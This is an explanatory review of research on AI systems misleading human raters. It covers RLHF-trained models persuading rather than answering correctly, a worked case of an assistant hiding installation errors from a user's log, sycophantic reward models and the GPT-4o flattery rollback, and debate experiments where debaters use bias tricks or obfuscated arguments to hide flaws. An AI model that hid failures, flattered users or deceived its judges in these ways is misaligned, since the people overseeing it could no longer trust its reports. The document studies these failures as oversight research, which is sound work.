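A later examination of the code casts doubt on much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the experiment and noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced the likely cause to how the code handled the stories.

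During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the model could process 4,096. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the questions, so in most cases the model being trained could only guess.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but no part of the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. In terms of the formula, nearly all of the reward came from plausibility rather than correctness. Since the model being trained couldn't find the answer, it had little to learn from this reward except how to persuade.

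Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, whereas the original training had not improved it.

They repeated only the reading task with a general-purpose reward model, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In an intermediate run, they kept the new model and instructions but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the pattern they were looking for, with reward rising as accuracy falls, had already disappeared.

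That intermediate run conflicts with their summary's claim that the missing text alone caused the pattern, because the pattern did not return when they cut the stories again. The change of model or instructions must also have contributed, but they didn't test the two separately. The missing text does explain why accuracy couldn't rise, since restoring the stories made a large difference.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that real people often have no time to read a long article before rating an answer about it, and that a reward model without the story imitates such raters. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended because they neither instructed the models to deceive nor rewarded deception directly. They added that popular training software also cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long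 ones. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper never mentions these choices, and think they were more likely bugs.

The reply is fairly persuasive about the reward model, because a judge who sees an argument without the story resembles the rater who reads about the handrail without knowing Rule 407. It is much less persuasive about the model under training. The usual worry is that an AI system knows more than its raters, but a system that has seen only a few hundred words of a long story doesn't. A model with access to the truth might learn to tell it, because true claims are often easier to defend.

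In the programming experiment, the reward came from two easy tests per problem rather than human ratings, so the result is evidence about weak automatic checks and applies to raters only by analogy. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code had cut off part of the problem description in about a third of cases, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs. They suspect that these faults explain some of the effect but would be surprised if they explained most of it.

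The experiment still supports a narrower claim, that training against a reward that didn't track correctness produced text that misled real people, including people who had the relevant passage in front of them. Nobody has shown that this result came from a mistake in the human data. But the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a well-built system, and the figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are poor estimates of it. The corrected run doesn't show that the problem goes away, because it measured accuracy, which can rise while the remaining errors become more convincing, as the worked example illustrates. Testing this would require showing the corrected model's wrong answers to people.

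### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also make mistakes because part of the evidence is hidden from her. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its main example, an AI assistant tries to install software on a user's computer and fails. The assistant can leave the error message in the log or send it where the user won't see it. Someone who reads a log without errors can't be sure whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failure.

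Suppose a failed installation is worth −10 points to the user and an untouched system is worth zero. If the log shows an error, she values the outcome at −10. If the log shows no error, she thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing happened and a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so she values the outcome at −1. Hiding the error therefore earns the assistant nine points, although the software is just as broken. Her belief about clean logs might have been sensible before training, but training makes it wrong by teaching the assistant to hide errors.

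Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as how much better an outcome looks than it is, and underestimation error as how much worse it looks. Averaged over everything a system does, its apparent value equals its true value plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. When raters see only part of what happens, RLHF maximises apparent value.

The proof compares the system that is truly best with the system that looks best. The system that looks best can't have a higher true value or a lower apparent value than the other. Unless the two are equal on both counts, apparent value minus true value must be larger for the system that looks best. So people must overestimate it more than the truly best system, underestimate it less, or both.

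*When Your AIs Deceive You* calls the harmful form of overestimation deceptive inflation, in which the system looks better partly because people have become more mistaken about it. Reducing underestimation is harmless in itself, since people should know about good work. It becomes a failure, called overjustification, when the system sacrifices real value to make its work look good. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that clutters its output with long logs. An explanation that spends three extra paragraphs reassuring the reader might be a mild form of overjustification.

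If a correct answer is worth one point and a wrong answer nothing, and a rater either approves or rejects each answer, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved. The theorem doesn't determine how large this share will be. It also assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that training reaches the optimum.

The staircase rater's situation is slightly different. She has the whole explanation but lacks the knowledge to judge it, so a fuller log wouldn't help. But the two problems look alike in training, because the reward depends on what the rater believes rather than on what is true, which determines the answer's value.

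Lang and colleagues also ask whether a developer could correct for the problem by modelling what raters believe when they see only part of what happened. This improved results in small experiments. However, the developer has to know those beliefs, and even then raters' choices sometimes fit several different accounts of what they value. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, because they would know how much evidence a clean log provides, though raters who knew that much would hardly need the log.

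### Agreement as a rewarded feature

Sycophancy is a useful comparison because researchers have followed it further through training than they have followed confidence. The cue here is agreement with what the user believes. According to Shapira and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

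Shapira and colleagues work out when such a preference produces a biased reward. Counting how often raters prefer agreement isn't enough, because Bradley–Terry scores depend on the logarithm of the odds. For example, a question that contains a mistake might have ten pairs of answers. In nine pairs, raters choose the answer that accepts the mistake 60% of the time. In the tenth, that answer is so absurd that 99% of raters choose the correction. The average log-odds slightly favours correction, even though most raters preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

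Where raters can recognise a really bad answer, there are some grounds for optimism, because a few decisive rejections can outweigh a mild general bias. Raters who can't follow the subject will make fewer of these rejections, since an answer that a lawyer would find terrible may look ordinary to someone without legal training.

The researchers also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The corrections had a higher average score in most cases, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of questions, which is often enough to affect many conversations.

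They then optimised harder for the score by having a language model write several responses and keeping the one that scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the share of sycophantic responses rose on questions where the average score favoured agreement and fell on questions where it favoured correction. A different model had written the responses used to measure the averages, so this was an independent test of the theory's prediction. The result supports the view that the same optimisation can make a model more honest or less honest, depending on the reward.

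A developer could respond by subtracting points from answers that contain the cue. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making agreement more common without changing the rest of the reward. The same calculation works for confidence. In the first worked example, subtracting about 0.72 points from every confident answer would keep confident answers at 50% of the total, and accuracy would rise to 66%. Detecting the cue reliably is difficult, because a model can imply agreement without stating it, and a system trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

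### Users' feedback and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

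The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said users' feedback had probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the button ratings contributed.

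The formula shows how a modest change in weights could have such an effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point below an honest one on the main reward and one point above it on users' feedback. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and users' feedback has the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the main reward's weight falls to 45%, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, so training now favors it even though neither reward has changed. With a β of 0.5, a model that starts by flattering 20% of the time would end at about 10% in the first case and 23% in the second.

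Paid annotators usually rate answers to other people's questions, follow written guidelines and have no stake in the result. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are choosing to rate their own conversations, and may care a great deal about what the answer implies, as a landlord asking about a handrail would. Unlike annotators, users sometimes find out later whether the advice worked, but a rating given right after reading can't reflect that.

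Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows much about ordinary training on annotators' ratings. The GPT-4o episode is therefore good evidence that a commercial model can drift towards telling people what they like to hear. It is weaker evidence about raters who approve explanations they can't follow, because most users could understand the flattery.

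The episode also shows that approval can mislead the people checking a model. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its other tests generally looked good. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. The trial had measured the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a model trained to earn good ratings was always likely to do well in it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems like sycophancy even when such trials look favourable.

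## Debate before human judges

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment heard one model argue for one answer, and nobody else in the conversation had a reason to expose the evidence it had made up. Debate adds an opponent who has that reason. Suppose a second AI system attacks the answer about the handrail by quoting the exception in Rule 407 and pointing out that the landlord denies controlling the staircase. The rater still knows almost no law, but she no longer has to suspect on her own that an exception exists. She can judge the one step that fails instead of the whole explanation. She only has to check that the rule contains those words and that the landlord says the staircase belongs to the shop next door.

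A debate can settle a question even if the debaters leave most of the arguments unsaid. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of two AI systems debating whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. One argues against Bali because the person's passport won't arrive in time. The other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. Neither mentions the heat or the cost of the flight. But if both are good at predicting which arguments will win, the judge can assume that the loser had no better argument.

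Debate assumes that truth is easier to defend than falsehood before the particular judge. The opponent of a correct answer will also claim to have found a flaw, so the judge has to tell genuine objections from bogus ones. Suppose each debater raises one objection, and the judge accepts 80% of genuine objections and 30% of bogus ones. If she accepts only one objection, she rejects the answer it attacks. Otherwise, she chooses at random. She then picks the correct answer 75% of the time, which is one half plus half the difference between the two acceptance rates. If bogus objections convince her as often as genuine ones, she is right only half the time. Her accuracy also depends on the honest debater's skill. If that debater misses the real flaw in half of the debates and instead raises an objection no more convincing than a bogus one, her accuracy falls from 75% to about 63%.

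Irving and Askell thought that debate might amplify a judge's existing abilities. A judge who is biased but willing to change her mind could reach better conclusions than she would alone, while a judge who rejects every challenge to her beliefs would reward debaters for exploiting those beliefs. Debate might then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They called this only an intuition and said nobody knew which side of the threshold people are on.

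They therefore proposed experiments in which people played all the roles, since the AI systems of 2019 were far too weak to debate in ordinary language. The experimenter should know the right answer, the wrong answer should be plausible, and the judge should know less than the debaters but be able to check some facts. The debaters also need to be good at winning, because honest debaters beating clumsy liars is little evidence of what a system would learn after millions of debates. In an informal trial on theoretical computer science, a layperson misunderstood the question and so picked the lying expert, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. Letting the judge ask questions fixed this in the next trial.

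### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Earlier experiments with debates of only one or two turns had found no benefit. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They used difficult questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues later used. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. In debate, two people argued for opposing answers. In consultancy, one person argued for one of the two answers, which the researchers chose at random. The judge could comment or ask questions between rounds and decided when to stop.

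Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates also took fewer rounds on average (2.7 compared with 4). But the comparison was not perfectly controlled. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 students from New York University's debate team and 6 members of the research team. The researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began, and by then the mix of participants had changed.

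The judges were less good at recognizing when they might be wrong. Their score for each session was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer a 50% chance would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds explains much of the shortfall in consultancies, but confident mistakes also lowered scores sharply, since a judge who gave the correct answer only a 5% chance lost 4.3 points.

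When GPT-4 replaced the humans as debater and consultant, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. They were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the correct one (74%), and an opponent can add little when a consultant's false claims are already obvious. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

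*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters on questions from the same dataset. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story chose the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies had the same limit on total length. In the final test, 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong about 40% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript.

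The researchers also varied how persuasive the debaters and consultants were, this time with AI judges. Selecting harder for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This bears on the premise that training strengthens whatever raters reward, because selecting for approval favoured better deception in consultancy but helped the side with the correct answer more than its opponent in debate. However, choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts is much weaker than training, and the models had already had training that discouraged dishonesty. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

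### Why the judges were wrong

Both groups of researchers read the transcripts of the sessions that went wrong and recorded the causes. They could assign several causes to one error, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause, as a share of wrong judgements | Debate, Khan and colleagues | Debate between people, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | Consultancy with people, Michael and colleagues |
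|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange confusing even to an attentive judge | 9% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Judge inattentive | 25% | 38% | 11% | 20% |
| Correct side used its evidence poorly | 67% | 46% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct debater didn't answer the opponent properly | 26% | 21% | – | 0% |
| Judge misled by intuition | 5% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer | – | – | 74% | 52% |

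The last row applies only to consultancies, because in a debate the opponent can supply the missing evidence. The figures for consultancies are 74% and 52%.

Confusion about the debate rarely caused judges' errors. It contributed to 9% of the errors in the debates that Khan and colleagues studied, or about one debate in a hundred. In the debates between people, it contributed to 4% of the errors, which is a single case. Weak advocacy was the most common cause in both experiments. The story often contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater with the correct answer didn't quote it. More skilled debaters could fix that, although more skill at arguing for the wrong answer might undo some of the gain.

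The usual problem in consultancies was the same one the staircase rater has. The adviser quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if the adviser offered none, she couldn't tell whether he was hiding it or none existed.

These judges lacked information more than ability. Anyone can understand a passage from a short story once they see it, and a lay rater can probably do the same with the exception in Rule 407. The low rate of confusion may not carry over to a proof or a diagnosis, where the judge might not understand the decisive step even after an opponent points it out. Khan and colleagues also selected judges partly for the quality of their written explanations, which would tend to exclude people who were easily confused.

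### Quotations the judge can trust

In both experiments, software marked a quotation as genuine if it matched the story word for word, so judges could rely on quotations without trusting either debater. When Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Without such marks, a debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer was correct, and a judge who had never seen the story couldn't object.

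Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered, but only with AI judges. The judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, and their accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote. Arguments in the debaters' own words therefore helped the side with the wrong answer more than the side with the right one. The same might hold for people, but the researchers kept the arguments in the human experiment because a bare list of quotations is unnatural to read.

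A genuine quotation can still mislead. The first sentence of Rule 407, quoted exactly, supports the wrong answer about the handrail. The software would confirm that the words are in the rule, but an opponent would have to add the words that come next. Quotations also work best when the answer is in a text. In 26% of the errors in debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting, and the same is probably true of many questions in science or medicine.

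### Judges who already have a view

Almost none of the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues had an opinion about the story before the debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people have strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics and asked them to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o, which had sources to cite, argued both sides in debates and a randomly assigned side in consultancies. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after each debate or consultancy.

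| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Overall, judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Most of the advantage came from judges with mainstream views, whom consultancy made less accurate. Among sceptics, the gap was under five points and could easily be due to chance. Accepting the scientific consensus about the pandemic did little to help judges assess individual claims, since both groups started with similar accuracy.

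Consultancy also made judges more confident in their wrong answers. When mainstream judges were wrong both before and after a consultancy, their confidence rose by an average of 20 points, compared with 9.9 points for debate. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

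The researchers' figures suggest that people tend to defer to an adviser who disagrees with them, although the researchers conclude that such an adviser often provokes resistance. When the adviser argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched sides in about 60% of sessions. Judges who were initially wrong switched 75% of the time, and those who were initially right switched 51% of the time. An opponent to argue against the adviser would be most useful to the judges who were initially right. Mainstream judges abandoned correct answers much less often in debates (8.6% of all sessions) than with the adviser alone (22.9%).

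*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a similar pattern but lower accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, before non-experts. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier debates. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not really change with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

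The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between the final accuracies could be due to chance, even though the rise within the debate group was significant. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. The debaters had no private text to quote from, which may be one reason these judges' final accuracy was so far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported.

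### Tricks that favour one side

If judges respond to surface cues, a debater can use them whether its answer is right or wrong. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 participants and 68 AI debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side also used one of four techniques: anchoring (repeatedly returning to facts from the opening statements), faulty logic, technical jargon, or wordiness. Each participant read one debate, but not the story, and chose a suspect.

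The techniques shifted judgements by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for extra length. None of these was statistically significant, and the data don't show that any technique worked better than another.

The figure of 8.6 is half the difference between how often participants chose the first speaker when that speaker used a technique (66.9%) and when the second speaker did (49.7%). In debates without a technique, they chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. So the techniques seem to have helped second speakers a lot but not first speakers. But only 72 people read the debates without a technique, too few to be confident about the difference.

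The researchers also screened the debates, keeping an altered version only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the technique and moved none away. The result therefore applies to techniques that had already swayed an AI judge, and jargon or padding picked at random might have less effect. The screening is still fairly realistic for training, because rewarding a model for winning would also reinforce whatever had worked.

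Participants' confidence was no guide to their accuracy. Those who rated it at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. When Khan and colleagues showed judges finished debate transcripts, by contrast, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. Quotations checked against the story may explain part of the difference, but the detective stories were also harder, because the researchers had chosen innocent suspects whom many earlier readers had thought guilty.

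Knowing about a bias didn't help either. People who said they were familiar with the technique in their debate chose the side using it just as often as people who weren't. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was using a technique chose that side less often than the other participants did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no more accurate. That makes sense, because the side using the technique was right about half the time, so choosing it less often meant losing correct answers as well as avoiding wrong ones.

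Liu and colleagues also report that participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when that accuser spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

Participants were right in about 52% of all debates and about 51% of the unaltered ones. For these four stories, debate gave judges almost no useful information, even without added jargon. The experiment had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether having an opponent reduced the effect of the techniques. The two sides also never used techniques in the same debate. In a trained system, both debaters would learn the same techniques, which might cancel out or might make the evidence even harder to find.

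### How often the adviser is wrong

The experiments that found an advantage for debate compared it with an adviser who was wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this rate so that the judge would have no reason to favour either answer in advance, as in a debate, and to represent a worst case of RLHF in which the model has learned to sound right regardless of the truth. They acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a related point about everyday use, where a person usually reviews one model's answer.

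Open consultancy is harder for debate to beat, because a judge can do well just by agreeing with a good model. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges agreed with the adviser in about 84% of sessions where it argued for the correct answer and about 63% where it argued for the wrong one. If those rates stayed the same, the judges' accuracy would rise with the adviser's.

| Adviser is right | Judges' accuracy with the adviser | Accuracy from always agreeing | Judges' accuracy with debate |
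|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% of the time | 79% | 90% | 70% |

Once the adviser is right about 70% of the time, judges do no better with a debate than with the adviser. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, judges would do better to believe whatever it says than to judge a debate. The rates would probably change, though, because judges who knew that the adviser was usually right would agree with it more.

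The blanket approver showed that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. Among 100 answers from the adviser who is right 90% of the time, judges who heard only the adviser would approve about six of the ten wrong answers and reject about 14 of the 90 correct ones. Judges who heard a debate would approve three wrong answers but reject 27 correct ones. A user should therefore prefer the adviser, but a developer collecting ratings should prefer the debate, because its discrimination is about 40 points, compared with about 21 for the adviser.

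The usual comparison is reasonable if the question is about training. When the adviser is wrong half the time, a judge's accuracy depends only on how well she can tell right advice from wrong. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* extends this approach.

The *Benchmark*, published in 2025, scores a method by how strongly it rewards truthfulness. In its tests, more capable judges strengthened the reward for truthfulness in debate but not in consultancy.

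Errors that a model is assigned to defend may still be easier to catch than its own mistakes. If a model gets a question wrong on its own, a copy of it acting as the opponent may make the same mistake and never raise the decisive objection. Only an experiment in which the model chooses its own answers would include such mistakes.

Recent studies with human judges don't fill this gap. Rahman's and Carro's teams both assigned the adviser a side. Recchia and colleagues tested open consultancy with people, but compared it with open consultancy plus added help rather than with debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the quality of reward labels produced by debate and consultancy, but helping people is not its main focus. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues cite only one experiment that let debaters choose their position, by Kenton and colleagues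 in 2024, and its judges were AI models.

A suitable experiment would let a model choose its answer, then have some people hear only its explanation and others hear an opponent as well. The researchers would need to report approval of correct and incorrect answers separately and include enough of the model's own mistakes to measure how many the opponent exposed.

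## Arguments too complex for any judge to follow

An opponent helps the judge only if it can find the flaw in an argument. In the handrail debate it can, because the flaw is one missing sentence of Rule 407. But a long argument can contain a mistake that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find, even when the opponent knows the conclusion is false. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI found such arguments while testing debate with people.

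In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work from late 2019 in which debaters who understood physics argued about short, tricky puzzles in front of judges who found the puzzles confusing. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, partly because dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject. The researchers therefore made debates recursive. Each debater backs its position with a few short claims, the other objects, and the next round covers only one of the objections, so that the judge eventually decides a single narrow point.

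### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Narrowing the debate made vague words more useful to a dishonest debater. One puzzle concerns an iceberg floating in a tub, with a large air bubble inside the ice. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub doesn't have to overflow, because the air no longer pushes any water aside. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The debater could choose whichever meaning suited the step under attack. Judges couldn't simply punish vagueness, because honest debaters also had to fit each argument into 250 characters.

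Cross-examination removes this kind of ambiguity. The opponent questions copies of the debater made right after the vague statement, so they can't know which step later came under attack. Here it would ask whether the displacement includes the air. If the copies consistently say no, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to overflow, and if they say yes, it attacks the claim that displacement increases. If their answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

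Developers can copy an AI system but not a person, so the researchers devised substitutes for copying in human debates, such as questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement. Cross-examination seemed promising to them in several practical examples. In an idealised model, it also allows debate to settle questions whose proofs are exponentially long, but that model gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so they can find any flaw that exists.

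### A flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limits that a dishonest one can exploit without being vague. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020) and use formal logic to show how to build such an argument.

Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims: that A is true, and that A implies F. Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. The debater then splits both claims in the same way, using new statements. Each round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims. The debater doesn't know which one is false,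 because it never found out whether A was true, and an equally capable opponent doesn't know either.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false. Each step looks 99% likely to be true, so the honest opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. If the judge has time to check one step, chosen at random, she has a 1% chance of finding the mistake.

If sound and flawed arguments are the same length, a judge who makes one check per argument and accepts every argument that passes will accept all the sound ones and 99% of the flawed ones, a difference of 1 percentage point. With ten checks, the difference is 10 points. To reach 50, she would have to check half of every argument, which is the work that debate was supposed to save her.

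The judge could instead reject all such arguments. Her false-positive rate would fall to zero, but so would her approval rate for correct answers, leaving her with zero discrimination. Sound and flawed arguments look the same to her. If she is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, she can be only about 37% sure that all of them are true, and a dishonest opponent can claim that there must be a mistake somewhere even when the argument is sound. To be 90% sure of a sound argument, she would have to be about 99.9% sure of each step, which is a lot to ask of a layperson.

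Sometimes a judge can have reason to distrust a flawed argument even if nobody can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, although quick tests prove that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some chosen size and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. The honest debater might still convince the judge that a mistake is much harder to find in a factoring argument than in the proof that the test works. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to defeat a real debate.

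Their physics puzzles worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, and honest arguments were long and delicate too. One commenter suggested debating whether the dishonest argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion of an argument may rest on having solved many physics problems and sensing that one approach will get messy, which is hard to demonstrate to a layperson. This limits debate generally, because experts can be justifiably confident of many answers without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

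The evidence consists of examples, without a measured failure rate. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes in the flawed arguments. In 2025 Barnes said that the method for building such arguments might not work for every claim, and that her honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

Independent evidence helps because one hidden flaw is no longer enough to make the conclusion fail. If the conclusion fails only when at least 30 of the 100 steps are false, checking ten random steps would expose at least one false step in about 98% of the arguments whose conclusions fail.

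### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds on this difference. One AI system, the prover, makes an argument. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true and no longer has to name the false one.

1. The prover answers a question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
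2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these probabilities imply a different probability for the current claim from the one the estimator gave before, the prover gains in proportion to the gap, provided it predicted the direction. If it predicted the opposite direction, it loses the same amount. The estimator's score is the reverse.
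5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly. The person's verdict then settles the prover's last prediction.

The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer fits the estimator's first probability, and the stakes rise with each round.

In the 100-step example, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. Each step then has a 99% probability of being true and the whole argument has a probability of zero, so the estimates are consistent. Suppose the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens 99 times in a hundred, and loses 0.99 if the step is false, so on average it gains nothing. An honest prover with 100 true steps gains 0.01 every time against the same estimates.

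The stability assumption is needed because a gain of 0.01 is a weak training signal. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step can make it certain that one of them is false. By contrast, an argument might conclude that most studies find a drug works because 40 out of 60 do. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten or more are wrong is at most 4%, however their errors are related, so ρ is 4.

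Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting, if its argument is stable and it knows the answers to its own subclaims. With three rounds, that minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but 1/100,000,000 if ρ is 100. They also prove that for any prover, honest or not, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that lies more often therefore receives less reward, even if its lies are obfuscated.

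The second proof shows that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. But the proof constructs that estimator using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find one some other way. The computing power required also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so a prover would have to split the 100 steps a few at a time. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from how the preprint defined stability.

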